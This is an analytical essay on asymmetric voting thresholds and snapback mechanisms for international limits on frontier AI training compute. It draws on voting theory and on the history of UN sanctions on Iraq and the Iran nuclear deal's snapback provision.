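# Asymmetric voting thresholds for lifting and reimposing limits on frontier AI, and the record of snapback designs

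## What it means for limits to be harder to lift than to restore

An asymmetric voting threshold is a rule under which relaxing a restriction takes more votes than restoring it. Suppose a council of fifteen states limits how much computation anyone may use to train a single AI model. Raising the limit takes ten votes, while lowering it again takes eight or, in a stricter version of the rule, a notice from one member. No AI treaty in force contains such a rule, but diplomats and legislators have written similar ones for other purposes, most famously for UN sanctions on Iran. The record of those rules under political pressure is the best available evidence of how one might work for AI.

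Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which are usually also the ones trained with the most computation. That computation is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, and a compute cap limits the FLOP that may be used to train one model. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) examines an agreement of this kind and describes relaxing it as gradually raising the cap, with a high enough cap amounting to no agreement. Finke also points out that AI can progress while a cap holds, because better data and algorithms let developers get more from the same computation. As training runs of a given size come to produce more capable models, a council might therefore want to lower a cap that it had never raised.

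The usual reason for the asymmetry is that one mistake is harder to undo than the other. If the council raises the cap too early, someone may train a dangerous model that nobody can recall, whereas lowering the cap unnecessarily only delays some benefits.

That reasoning is plausible, but it leaves out how the rule affects the members. When raising the cap takes ten votes out of fifteen, six members can hold it down indefinitely, whatever the other nine think of the danger. Finke expects some parties to spend resources keeping an agreement in place even after safe development becomes possible. Finke also expects governments to want a plausible way out, since their views on AI may change faster than their views on most things. A government that sees no lawful way to relax the limit has more reason to break it. How much this matters depends on whether the other members could stop a violator.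 Finke assumes that they could not, and that states would comply mainly to protect their reputations.

### The parts of the rule

The lifting threshold is the number of votes needed to relax or end a restriction (ten in the example). The reimposing threshold is the number of votes, or the single notice, needed to bring a relaxed restriction back. The outcome does not depend on these two numbers alone, though they get most of the attention.

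The return of a restriction starts with a trigger, which is a formal act by a state or an official, or a vote. In the strict version of the example, the trigger is one member's notice, and the designer has to decide whether the other members may vote to stop the restriction from returning. That vote is called the override vote. A snapback is a rule under which suspended restrictions return automatically after a trigger unless an override vote stops them.

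The remaining part is the default, meaning what holds if the council adopts no decision in time. Suppose the council has raised its cap from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP, and a year later eight members want to keep the higher cap while seven want the old one back. If lowering the cap takes eight votes, the seven fall one short and the higher cap stays. Suppose instead that any one of the seven can start a snapback by sending a notice, and that overriding it takes ten votes. The eight then fall two short, and the old cap returns. The members want the same things in both cases, but the first vote is on whether to lower the cap and the second is on whether to keep it, so a failure to decide favours a different side.

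If an event such as a serious AI accident triggers the return of a restriction, someone who wants the restriction back can try to cause one. Finke raises this worry about agreements that would relax only in the absence of AI incidents, since an opponent of relaxation could stage some. Letting a state trigger the return on its own judgment avoids this problem but requires trusting that state's motives.

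### The Security Council and the reverse veto

The UN Security Council has fifteen members. Five are permanent (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), and the General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. Under Article 27(3) of the UN Charter, a substantive decision, such as one on sanctions, needs nine votes in favour and no permanent member voting against it. A permanent member that abstains does not block the decision. Procedural decisions need votes from any nine members and cannot be vetoed.

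The UN Security Council needs nine votes and no veto from a permanent member either to impose sanctions or to lift them. The rule is formally symmetric, but in practice the veto protects whatever is already in place. Any one of the five permanent members can block sanctions before the council imposes them. Once the council has imposed sanctions with no end date, lifting them takes a new decision, which any permanent member can also veto.

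In August 1990, days after Iraq invaded Kuwait, the UN Security Council banned almost all trade with the country and set no end date. Resolution 687, which followed the war in April 1991, tied the end of the ban on Iraqi exports to the council's agreement that Iraq had met its disarmament obligations, and that agreement could be vetoed. Russia, France and China came to favour easing the embargo during the 1990s, but the United States could block any resolution to lift it. From 1996 the council let Iraq sell oil to pay for humanitarian supplies, but the embargo ended only in May 2003, after the American-led invasion.

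David Caron, an American scholar of international law, named this power the "reverse veto" in the *American Journal of International Law* in 1993. The power depended on the embargo having no end date. If the embargo had lapsed every year unless the council renewed it, each renewal would have needed nine votes, and a permanent member friendly to Iraq could have ended the embargo by vetoing the renewal.

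The Iran nuclear deal gave the idea a second sense. Iran concluded the deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), with six powers and the EU in July 2015. Under Security Council resolution 2231, adopted six days later, a participant's complaint of serious non-performance leads to a vote on a new resolution to keep the UN sanctions lifted, and the sanctions return if it fails. All five permanent members would ordinarily have had to accept a return of the sanctions, but this procedure allowed one of them to bring it about alone. Some council diplomats called this "reversing the power of the veto", according to Sievers and Daws (2015), in *Will the Iran Plan of Action “snapback” provision have a wider impact*.

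"Reverse veto" can refer to both the power to keep sanctions and the power to bring them back, as long as the difference is clear. The sanctions on Iraq had stayed in force, so the United States needed no trigger to preserve them. Under the Iran deal, the council had already lifted the sanctions, and a permanent member could not use its veto to restore them until a participant had complained. Caron's reverse veto therefore makes a restriction hard to lift, while the Iranian version makes a lifted restriction easy to restore. The proposed rules for AI would do both.

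In the Iran case, the E3 are France, Germany and the United Kingdom, acting together under the JCPOA. The 1737 Committee, named after the resolution that set it up in 2006, is the Security Council committee that supervises UN sanctions on Iran.

The device was not entirely new in 2015. The Security Council's sanctions committees decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a decision. Sievers and Daws report that some committees have at times avoided this by using "negative consensus", under which a decision takes effect unless every member rejects it, though the practice was not widespread. Negative consensus is an extreme form of what might be called a reverse vote, in which a measure passes unless a stated majority, or everyone, votes against it.

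John Bolton, a former American ambassador to the UN, complained in August 2015 that the Iran procedure had set a precedent for defeating the veto, including America's. Sievers and Daws reply that any permanent member could have vetoed resolution 2231, and that a later resolution with a similar provision would almost certainly need the permanent members' consent too. They seem to be right about the Security Council. Their reply also suggests that the hard bargaining over an AI council would take place before states joined, because a state that feared another member's notice could refuse to join.

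### Where AI diplomacy stands

Treaties that would apply such rules to AI exist only as proposals, though some are full drafts. Finke describes efforts towards any international agreement as still at a very early stage, and notes that people have paid little attention to how one would be weakened or ended, because the first proposals concentrated on the restrictions themselves. Older treaties are of limited help. Finke reviewed the exit terms of nuclear, naval, biological and environmental agreements and found none that specified the conditions under which the whole treaty would end because it had achieved its purpose. The terms mostly dealt with states that want to leave early.

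Governments had not come close to negotiating a compute cap by the end of November 2026. They were mainly discussing how to warn one another of accidents, test models and keep humans in control.

Talks between the United States and China matter most for a cap, because a limit that left out either country would not cover much of the frontier. The two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. Both describe exchanges of views on risks and benefits, with the next due in or by November, and a channel for communicating about incidents. The White House text calls the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", after President Trump's preferred term for AI in general, while the Chinese text calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". China's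 foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, as Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports, but did not adopt it.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the aims more fully in a speech in November. He expects the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models before release and to warn each other promptly of serious incidents, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Paul Triolo, a China and technology specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that before the warning channel could work, each government would have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. A snapback for AI would need much the same groundwork, since a state can hardly give notice of a danger that its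 developers have kept from it.

Triolo thinks the channel could stay useful in times of tension. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, is less hopeful about anything larger. He told a panel that September's modest results may be close to the most the relationship allows for now.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent told CNBC a day later that the two presidents had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military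 SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contains that agreement. It also quotes Trump's opposition to "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology. An American president who held that position would presumably reject a council with any power over training runs, whatever its voting thresholds.

Some limits already exist between the two countries, but Washington can tighten or relax them on its own authority. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, over Chinese objections that Global Times also reports. China has no vote on such export controls, and no rule requires the United States to restore one it has dropped.

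The wider efforts have produced appeals so far. The UN and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown that closed on 23 November. There, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to begin discussions on a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework" (quoted in dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*). Guterres, who leaves office at the end of December, wants states to develop the framework within a year, with independent testing of advanced models and cross-border reporting of serious incidents. Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* calls the closing declaration a political appeal and finds no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing.

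Part of the trouble is that governments may agree that AI is risky but have sharply different ideas of the risk. Goldberg, introducing an interview with Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, writes that the divide is greatest between richer and poorer countries. On a council of fifteen, such a split would decide votes. Members who worried mostly about being shut out of the technology would be slow to restore a cap meant to prevent a danger they considered remote.

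In the latest initiative, the British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told Parliament on 30 November that the world was nearing a turning point in AI development and that his government would seek common international controls on the most advanced models. The government plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to win support for an agreement named after Manchester, according to Al Bayan's *العالم أمام نقطة تحول.. بريطانيا تسعى لكبح تطور الذكاء الاصطناعي*. The plan covers human intervention when a system departs from its goals, reporting of risks and incidents by developers, evaluation by independent experts, and measures against misuse. It aims to set internationally agreed limits on acceptable risk while development continues, but it is still a non-binding proposal.

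## How unequal thresholds behave in a council of fifteen

The earlier example of a council of fifteen shows most of how the two thresholds interact. The council has n = 15 members and needs L = 10 votes to lift the limit and R = 8 votes to reimpose it. Assume for now that every member either supports the limit or wants it relaxed, and votes accordingly.

If ten or more members favour relaxation, they can lift the limit, and the five or fewer who disagree cannot reimpose it. If seven or fewer favour relaxation, the remaining eight or more can reimpose it. If eight or nine favour relaxation, they are too few to lift a limit that is in force, and their six or seven opponents are too few to restore one that has been lifted, so the status quo persists. Two councils with the same opinions could therefore be under different limits because one of them had a tenth vote for relaxation some years earlier.

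### Why the thresholds must add up to more than fifteen

Suppose instead that lifting takes eight votes (L = 8) and reimposing takes seven (R = 7). Eight members lift the limit, the other seven restore it the next day, and the eight lift it again, all without anyone changing their mind. This can happen whenever the council's n members are enough to form both groups at once, or L + R ≤ n. Preventing it requires L + R > n.

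Under that condition, any group large enough to lift the limit and any group large enough to reimpose it must share at least L + R − n members. With thresholds of ten to lift and eight to reimpose, they share at least three. If the council lifts the limit with exactly ten votes, three of those ten members must change their minds before it can reimpose the limit. Three of the eight must likewise change their minds before the council can lift a limit it reimposed with exactly eight votes, so in this sense the limit is no easier to restore than to lift.

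Thresholds of nine and nine also add up to eighteen, so three members must still switch. But nine supporters of relaxation could then lift the limit, and eight supporters of the limit could no longer restore it. The sum of the thresholds therefore determines how many members must switch, and the gap between them determines which side has the advantage when the council is closely divided.

The condition holds only if the thresholds count all members, not just the votes cast. Suppose lifting a limit requires two-thirds of the votes cast and reimposing it requires a simple majority. Six members vote to lift, three vote against and six abstain, so the limit is lifted. A month later the six abstainers join the three opponents and restore it by nine votes to six, although no one who voted to lift it has switched.

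Unequal thresholds give each member an equal vote but favor one outcome. May's theorem in voting theory holds that only majority rule satisfies four conditions on group decisions. Law & Liberty's *More on Supermajority Rules* explains that two of these are equal treatment of voters and of outcomes. A council that gives up equal treatment of outcomes needs a reason from outside the voting, such as the claim that one mistake is harder to undo than the other.

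### What one member's notice can do

If one member's notice is enough to reimpose the limit, R = 1, and the condition L + R > n requires L to be fifteen. If the treaty sets L at ten anyway and attaches no conditions to the notice, ten members can lift the limit, but any single opponent can restore it at once. A lasting relaxation therefore needs unanimity, whatever number the treaty gives for L. More generally, a relaxation lasts only if fewer than R members want to end it, so it needs at least n − R + 1 supporters. If any three members could restore the limit, a lasting relaxation would need thirteen supporters.

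If ten votes can override the trigger, as in the earlier example, one member can still start the process, but the limits return only if at least six members do not vote for the override. The trigger is then a right to force a new vote, in which supporters of relaxation must win ten votes again to keep the limits lifted.

Such a relaxation is still fragile. If it passed with exactly ten votes, one change of mind is enough to end it, compared with three under the rule that reimposing takes eight votes. Once a state has sent a notice, an existing relaxation now survives only if it has enough votes to be adopted afresh. This assumes that the triggering state cannot veto the override vote, as a permanent member of the Security Council could under the Iran deal. If it can, one state can again restore the limits alone.

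The table compares four ways of restoring the limit when lifting takes ten votes and every member takes a side.

| How the limit can return | Fewest members who can bring it back | Supporters a relaxation needs in order to last |
|---|---|---|
| Eight votes to reimpose | 8 | 8 |
| One notice, no override vote | 1 | 15 |
| One notice, override by ten votes | 6 | 10 |
| One notice, override by eight votes | 8 | 8 |

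The first and last rows look the same but differ when members abstain. Suppose seven members want to keep the relaxation, three want the limit back and five abstain. The three cannot reimpose the limit by an ordinary vote. But if one of them can send a notice, the limit returns because the seven lack the eight votes needed for an override. In a council where many governments have little stake in frontier AI, this difference might matter more than the thresholds.

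*Submajority Rules* (Vermeule 2005) examines rules that let a voting minority change the status quo, whereas a supermajority rule lets a minority block change. In the US Congress, one-fifth of the legislators present in either house can force a roll-call vote, and at various times a set minority of the House of Representatives could use the discharge rule to bring a bill out of committee. In both cases the minority gets a vote and the majority still decides the result. A trigger with an override vote works similarly, but those who want to keep the relaxation must meet a higher voting threshold. It also makes governments say openly, after a warning, that they still want the higher cap. A trigger without an override vote goes further, because the minority decides the result.

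### Evidence tests, delays and costs

Even with an override vote, one determined opponent could call the council back every week. Conditions on the trigger can discourage this, but they also change who holds power.

An evidence test requires the triggering state to show, for example, that a model trained under the higher cap has failed a safety evaluation. Its effect depends on who judges the evidence. If the council decides by eight votes whether the evidence is good enough, reimposing the limits in effect takes eight votes. If a panel of experts decides, governments will compete over who sits on the panel. If the triggering state judges its own case, the test stops nobody, although having to publish a weak case may embarrass some governments.

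A delay between the notice and the return of the limit gives time for talks and lets developers wind down training runs, but any danger remains during the delay. Without an override vote, a delay can also reverse the result for one-state triggers. Suppose a notice takes effect after thirty days, and ten members can lift the limit again as soon as it returns. The opponent sends another notice, another thirty days pass, and the limit is in force for only a moment each month. When L + R ≤ n, the side whose decisions take effect faster gets its way. The treaty would have to bar the council from lifting the limit again for some time after each return to keep the trigger effective. A similar bar on new notices after a successful override would stop an opponent from triggering the limit every week.

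The third option is to place a burden on any state that triggers the limit's return. A state would then send a notice only if the value it places on that return, multiplied by the chance that the override vote fails, exceeds the burden. This would deter a state that expects to be overridden, including one with good evidence but few allies. When several members want the limit back, each may also wait for another to send the notice. A deposit weighs more heavily on poor states, while a duty to halt one's own large training runs has no effect on a state that has none.

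### Members who doubt and members who refuse

One-state restoration amounts to unanimity only if every member who votes against relaxation would also send the notice. A member with only a mild doubt might vote no but not send it. With L = 10 and R = 1, a relaxation then lasts if ten members vote for it and none of the others objects strongly enough to trigger restoration.

*Get Rid of Unanimity Rule* (Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe, 2018) analyses a rule of this form, though for a single vote. Members may consent, dissent or veto, and a reform passes if enough of them consent and nobody vetoes. The paper compares this rule with ordinary unanimity, where a member can only consent or block. In the model, each member has private, imperfect evidence about whether the reform is good, and members do not share it before voting. Some members want the right decision, and others oppose the reform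 whatever the evidence.

In this setting, Bouton and colleagues prove that allowing dissent without a veto leaves no member worse off than unanimity does, and usually makes some better off. Under unanimity, a member with unfavourable evidence can change the result only if everyone else consents. Their consent suggests that they have favourable evidence, so the member is tempted to ignore its own evidence and consent too. If it can dissent without blocking, it can register its evidence and leave the result to the overall count. In an example with three members, whose evidence is right two times in three, unanimity leads about 88 percent of the time to the decision that the combined evidence supports, and the rule with dissent always does. This holds if the members settle on the better of two equilibria. In the other, they never dissent, and the two rules perform equally well.

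The same researchers tested the prediction at the University of Bonn (Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe 2017, *Unanimous rules in the laboratory*). Students in groups of nine had to guess which of two jars, red or blue, the computer had chosen. Each saw one ball drawn from the jar, and its colour matched the jar 70 percent of the time. Red was the status quo, and any member could block a switch to blue. In the second half of the sessions, groups whose members could either veto or dissent without blocking chose wrongly 12.7 percent of the time, against 38.3 percent under unanimity. Nearly all the improvement came from fewer groups wrongly staying with red. Students who saw a red ball blocked blue 47 percent of the time under unanimity, but vetoed it only 2.3 percent of the time when they could dissent instead.

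The advantage disappears when one piece of bad news should settle the matter. In a second version of the experiment, a red ball was thirty times as likely to come from the red jar as from the blue one, so it outweighed eight blue balls, which together favoured the blue jar by only about 16 to 1. Bouton and colleagues found no significant difference between the two rules, with mistakes 13.3 percent of the time when dissent was possible and 10.0 percent under unanimity, compared with 29.3 percent under simple majority rule. In a council of fifteen, however, the same red ball would be outweighed by fourteen blue ones, which favour the blue jar by about 128 to 1. A trigger that one state can use without an override vote therefore makes most sense for evidence strong enough to outweigh everything the other fourteen know, such as proof of a secret training run.

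The students all earned more when their group was right, but governments probably don't share an interest so fully. In the theory, a member who opposes the reform regardless of the evidence always vetoes it. If each of fifteen governments independently had a one-in-ten chance of being such a member, the chance that the council had none would be only about one in five.

### Readier to lift, slower to invest

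The usual argument for making limits easy to restore is that it makes cautious members more willing to lift them. For example, a member might gain 1 from a higher cap this year, then next year have a two-in-three chance of gaining 1 again and a one-in-three chance of losing 6 because the higher cap proves dangerous. If the member could not get the old cap back, its expected total over the two years would be 1 + 2/3 − 2, or −1/3, so it would vote no despite this year's gain. If it could be sure of restoring the cap before the harm, its expected total would be about 1.67, and it would vote yes.

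Suppose a developer must spend 11 on chips and buildings to use the higher cap, and earns 6 in each year the cap stays up. Two years bring in 12, for a profit of 1. With a one-in-three chance that the old cap returns after the first year, the expected income falls to 10 and the developer does not invest. The rule that wins the member's vote therefore makes the relaxation worth less to developers who must invest to use it.

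Dziuda and Loeper (2016), in *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo*, give formal support to the first half of this argument. They study bargaining in which preferences change over time and each agreement stays in force until the players reach another. The players disagree more often than they would under a fixed default, because a concession made now becomes the default in the next negotiation. If they are patient enough, even players with very similar preferences may never agree. A snapback partly breaks this link, because once a member sends a notice, the default is the old limit, however the council last voted. Members should then have less reason to refuse a relaxation that they would accept for now. The model does not include a trigger that a single state can use, so the point about snapbacks is an inference from it.

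*Learning While Voting* (Strulovici, 2010) presents a model that bears on both incentives. A group votes continually between a safe option, which gives everyone the same payoff, and a risky one, which turns out well for some members and badly for others. Members learn whether the risky option is good or bad for them only while the group uses it. In the basic version, each member has the same initial chance of gaining, independently of the others, and those who have not yet gained become more doubtful that they will as time passes. If the group returns to the safe option, it stays there, since nobody learns anything more. The risky option needs the same number of votes to continue as to start. A snapback with its override vote set at L closely resembles this model. Thresholds of ten and eight do not, because a relaxation that took ten votes to adopt could then survive with eight supporters.

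Strulovici identifies two dangers for voters. In the "loser trap", enough members have gained to keep the risky option in place, and the losers cannot get out. In "winner frustration", members who are unsure whether they will gain return the group to the safe option, and the winners lose their gains. Both dangers make a group give up the risky option sooner than a member deciding alone would. In Strulovici's numerical example, where the risky option pays winners ten times as much as the safe one, a lone decision maker continues until the chance of gaining falls to 1 percent. By the same formula, if fifteen voters decide by simple majority and seven know they have gained, the other eight stop at about 2.2 percent.

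Making it easier to return to the safe option reduces the loser trap but increases winner frustration. Strulovici proves that no fixed voting threshold is best in all circumstances. A threshold that rises over time on a schedule set at the start can produce the best result for the group. For example, a relaxation might need ten votes to continue in its first year and more later. But that proof applies when any news is good and silence is discouraging. A relaxed AI cap may be closer to the opposite case, in which news means accidents and silence is reassuring. Strulovici finds that in that case a group may stop too early or carry on too long, since members who have not been hurt can outvote those who have.

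Two complications weaken the first incentive. First, winners may gain political influence along with money, as Strulovici notes, and voters who foresee this will be more reluctant to try a change. Developers that had grown rich under a higher cap could make it hard to find eight votes to restore the old one, which is an argument for requiring fewer votes. Second, restoring a cap does not undo training that has already happened, and Strulovici leaves irreversible choices to later work. If restoration saved the cautious member only a tenth of its loss of 6, that member would go back to voting no.

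The second incentive has less theoretical support here. The closest concept is winner frustration, but the winners in Strulovici's model have votes and do not have to build anything in advance. None of the models described above includes an investor outside the council, so they cannot be used to estimate the size of the effect. Foreign companies' reluctance to return to Iran after the nuclear deal is more direct evidence, though they also had other reasons to stay away.

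An experiment in *Collective experimentation* (Freer, Martinelli and Wang, 2020) provides some evidence on whether the chance to reopen a decision does harm. It tested a simple model along the lines of Strulovici's. Groups using majority rule did better than groups using the rule that theory recommended, which allowed no votes in the intermediate stages of a trial. This result is mildly encouraging for reviewable relaxations, but the experiment did not give a single member the power to reopen a decision.

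A treaty could protect investors by barring notices for two years after each relaxation. In the example above, the developer would then invest, but the cautious member would vote no again. Compensating the developer works better. If it received 4 whenever the old cap returned, its expected income would rise to about 11.3 and it would invest. The cautious member could pay the full amount and still come out ahead by about a third. With fifteen members, each would prefer that the others paid, a free-rider problem that Strulovici also raises about side payments between voters.

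## How the Iran nuclear deal's sanctions snapback was designed

Between 2006 and 2010 the UN Security Council adopted six resolutions on Iran's nuclear programme. They demanded that Iran stop enriching uranium, a process that can yield fuel for power stations or material for bombs. Four of the six also imposed sanctions, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolutions on Iran*. The sanctions banned supplying Iran with nuclear and missile goods and, from 2010, heavy weapons, and froze the assets of listed people and companies.

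Under the JCPOA, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from these and other sanctions. Samantha Power, then the American ambassador to the UN, told the council that Iran would lose two-thirds of its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and 98 percent of its enriched uranium. Her speech and the text of the resolution are in the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015).

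Iran could restart its centrifuges on its own, and the United States and the EU could each restore their own sanctions. But restoring UN sanctions would ordinarily take a new Security Council resolution, which Russia or China could veto.

### The veto problem

Power said in May 2015 that the United States would make sure sanctions could return without a vote or the support of Russia and China. *U.S. Aims to Make Iran Nuclear Deal Immune to Russian, Chinese Veto* (The Moscow Times, 2015) reports that she had in mind the two countries' recent vetoes on Syria. Russia, China and Iran worried that Washington might force sanctions back on its own, especially if a Republican won the presidency in 2016. Vitaly Churkin, Russia's ambassador to the UN, insisted that there could be "no automaticity, none whatsoever" (The Algemeiner, *Russia Rejects Immediate Sanctions 'Snap-Back' Should Iran Break Nuclear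 Deal*).

A majority vote without vetoes might have met both concerns, but Russia and China traditionally rejected any measure that weakened their veto. Gérard Araud, the French ambassador in Washington, described an alternative in which sanctions would return automatically after a breach, and Russia or China would have to propose a vote to stop them. By the end of May the six powers had tentatively agreed on a mechanism, Western officials said in The Christian Science Monitor's *Six world powers agree on Iran 'snapback'*, but they did not describe its details. In the final version, which resembles the French idea, every permanent member kept its veto, but the vote would be on continuing sanctions relief.

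Ten years later, after the E3 had used the mechanism, Russia and Iran blamed each other for it. In *Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov’s remarks and answers to media questions* (2025), Russia's foreign minister traced it to direct talks between Mohammad Javad Zarif and John Kerry, then his Iranian and American counterparts. He said Iran accepted it because it was sure it would never break the deal. Iran International's *Russia seeks to keep Iran at odds with the world* (2025) reports Zarif's reply that the mechanism had replaced a much worse plan from Russia and France. That plan would have suspended the UN sanctions for only six months at a time, according to NIAC's *Zarif and Lavrov a clash of eras*.

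Both men had reasons to shift the blame. Lavrov's account fits poorly with reports from May 2015, in which a Western official said that Russia and China had accepted a mechanism and Iran had yet to do so. If Zarif described the rejected plan correctly, and each renewal needed a council vote, a permanent member could have ended the relief by vetoing the next renewal, without accusing Iran of anything. Zarif also said that the final version stopped any single country from using its veto to block or extend sanctions. This is only half right, because a permanent member could still use its veto to bring sanctions back, though not to prevent their return.

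### From complaint to notification

The dispute process in paragraph 36 of the JCPOA (German Federal Foreign Office, 2015) begins with a complaint to the Joint Commission, which is made up of the deal's participants. The commission has 15 days to resolve the issue. Any participant can then refer it to the foreign ministers, who have another 15 days.

Either the complaining or the accused participant can ask for an Advisory Board to consider the issue, alongside the ministers or instead of them. Each side appoints one member, and the third is independent. The board has 15 days to give a non-binding opinion, which the commission then has up to five days to consider. The whole process takes up to 35 days. The commission and the ministers can extend their own deadlines, but only by consensus, so the complaining state can block any extension.

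If that state is still dissatisfied and considers the breach "significant non-performance", it can stop carrying out its own commitments, notify the Security Council, or both. Neither the deal nor the resolution defines that phrase. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, reports on Iran's conduct, but the complaining state does not need the agency to confirm its claim.

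In June 2015, before the deal's text was final, Owen Alterman of Israel's Institute for National Security Studies listed three obstacles to a snapback in an article quoted by the American Center for Democracy: deciding whether Iran had broken the deal, enforcing the restored sanctions, and waiting for them to take effect. Alterman considered the first the main obstacle. The negotiators solved it by letting the complaining state decide whether Iran had broken the deal, but this did not make the sanctions easier to enforce or quicker to take effect.

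It is less clear how strictly a state must follow the dispute stages. Under paragraph 37 of the JCPOA, the notifying state must describe its good-faith efforts to exhaust them. But paragraph 10 of resolution 2231 only encourages participants to use those procedures, and under paragraph 11 the council's deadline runs from when it receives a notification. One side can argue that the council must act on any participant's notification, while the other can argue that a notification sent too early is invalid. Russia made the second argument against the E3 in 2025, according to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025).

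### From notification to the return of sanctions

Once a participant state has notified the council, any council member can submit a draft resolution to continue the relief. If none does within ten days, the council's president, a post that rotates monthly among the members, must submit one. The council must vote within 30 days of the notification.

If the council has not adopted such a resolution by then, the sanctions return at midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day. Under paragraph 12, the six earlier resolutions then apply as they did before. This happens whether the draft fails or never reaches a vote, so a council president friendly to Iran could not preserve the sanctions relief by refusing to hold a vote.

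The table shows the longest timeline for a dispute without extensions, assuming a state notifies the council as soon as the earlier stages end.

| Days after the complaint | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | A participant complains to the Joint Commission |
| 15 | Ministers, the Advisory Board or both take up the issue |
| 30 | The commission considers the board's opinion |
| 35 | The complaining state notifies the Security Council |
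| 45 | The president must submit a draft if no member has done so |
| 65 | The sanctions return at midnight unless the council has voted to continue the relief |

The sanctions can be kept from returning in two ways besides adopting that draft. Under paragraph 13, the notifying state can tell the council that the issue has been resolved. The council can also "decide otherwise" under paragraph 12, but this would take another resolution, which the same members could veto.

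A few exemptions would survive a return of the sanctions. For example, states could still help Iran redesign its Arak reactor, so that work required by the deal would not become illegal. Sievers and Daws (2020), in *Action initiated by three European countries on Iran’s nuclear programme*, point out that resolution 2231 does not specify which body would supervise restored sanctions, but they presume that the 1737 Committee would return along with the resolution that created it.

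Resolution 2231 used a reverse vote to ease supervised trade with Iran as well as to restore sanctions. When the Joint Commission recommended letting a state supply certain nuclear goods to Iran, the recommendation took effect unless the council rejected it within five working days. Since a rejection needed a resolution, any permanent member could protect the sale by vetoing that resolution.

### The dates

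The council voted only once on lifting the sanctions, in July 2015, when it decided that they would end once the IAEA reported that Iran had taken the required first steps. No member could therefore block the relief after the report arrived. The deal took effect 90 days after the council endorsed it, on Adoption Day, which SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, dates to 18 October 2015. The snapback was set to expire ten years later.

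| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 April 2015 | The six powers and Iran reach a framework agreement, and President Obama promises that sanctions can snap back |
| 14 July 2015 | The participants conclude the JCPOA |
| 20 July 2015 | The Security Council unanimously adopts resolution 2231 |
| 18 October 2015 | The JCPOA takes effect |
| 16 January 2016 | The IAEA confirms Iran's first steps, and the UN sanctions end |
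| October 2020 | The remaining UN restrictions on conventional arms are due to end |
| October 2023 | The remaining UN restrictions on missiles are due to end |
| 18 October 2025 | Resolution 2231, including the snapback, is due to expire |

To restore the sanctions before the deadline, a state had to notify the Security Council by about mid-September 2025. If it let every dispute stage run its full length, it had to complain by about mid-August.

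### Who could force a return

At the start, all five permanent members of the council were participants in the deal. Each could notify the council and then veto the draft that would continue the sanctions relief. The other fourteen members could not outvote it and could only try to persuade it to back down. Russia and China had this power as much as the Western states did, though they had little reason to use it.

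The notifying state did not have to introduce the draft resolution, because the Security Council's president would do so if nobody else did. It might not have needed to use its veto either. The Arms Control Association describes a permanent member introducing the draft and then vetoing it, which would also work.

Germany could notify the council as a participant in the deal, but it has no veto and sits on the council only when elected. After a German notification, the draft resolution to keep the sanctions lifted would need nine of the council's fifteen votes. If seven members voted against it or abstained, it would fail and the sanctions would return even without a veto.

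Sievers and Daws note that the drafters and later commentators concentrated on the permanent members, although this rule also gives the ten elected members influence. After a notification, seven elected members could restore the sanctions by abstaining on a resolution to continue the relief, even if all five permanent members supported it. In a vote on a new sanctions resolution, seven abstentions would have kept the sanctions off.

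The remaining participants had less power. The EU could complain under the JCPOA, but paragraph 11 of the resolution refers to a notification by a "participant State", and the EU is not a state. As a state, Iran could notify the council of a Western breach, but it would gain nothing because the UN sanctions apply only to Iran, as Sanction Law observes. Its real answer was to resume its nuclear work, which a senior Iranian diplomat described to Reuters during the talks as Iran's own "snapback".

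Being a participant therefore mattered as much as having a veto. A permanent member that had left the deal could still veto a draft resolution after another state sent a notification, but its own right to send one was doubtful. Most other council members rejected an American attempt to trigger snapback in 2020 for this reason.

### What limited the power

If a state was determined to trigger snapback, the dispute stages could delay it by about five weeks but not stop it. Paragraph 28 of the JCPOA committed the participants to act in good faith, but nobody had the authority to dismiss a complaint made in bad faith. Iran's likely response was a stronger deterrent than either the dispute stages or the good-faith commitment.

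Iran stated that it would treat any return of the sanctions as grounds to stop carrying out its commitments, in whole or in part. Paragraph 37 of the JCPOA and paragraph 13 of the resolution both record this. The notifying state therefore had to weigh the sanctions it would regain against the nuclear limits it might lose. Dubowitz (2015), a critic of the deal, argued to Congress that this gave Iran a "nuclear snapback" while the Western powers lacked an effective economic one.

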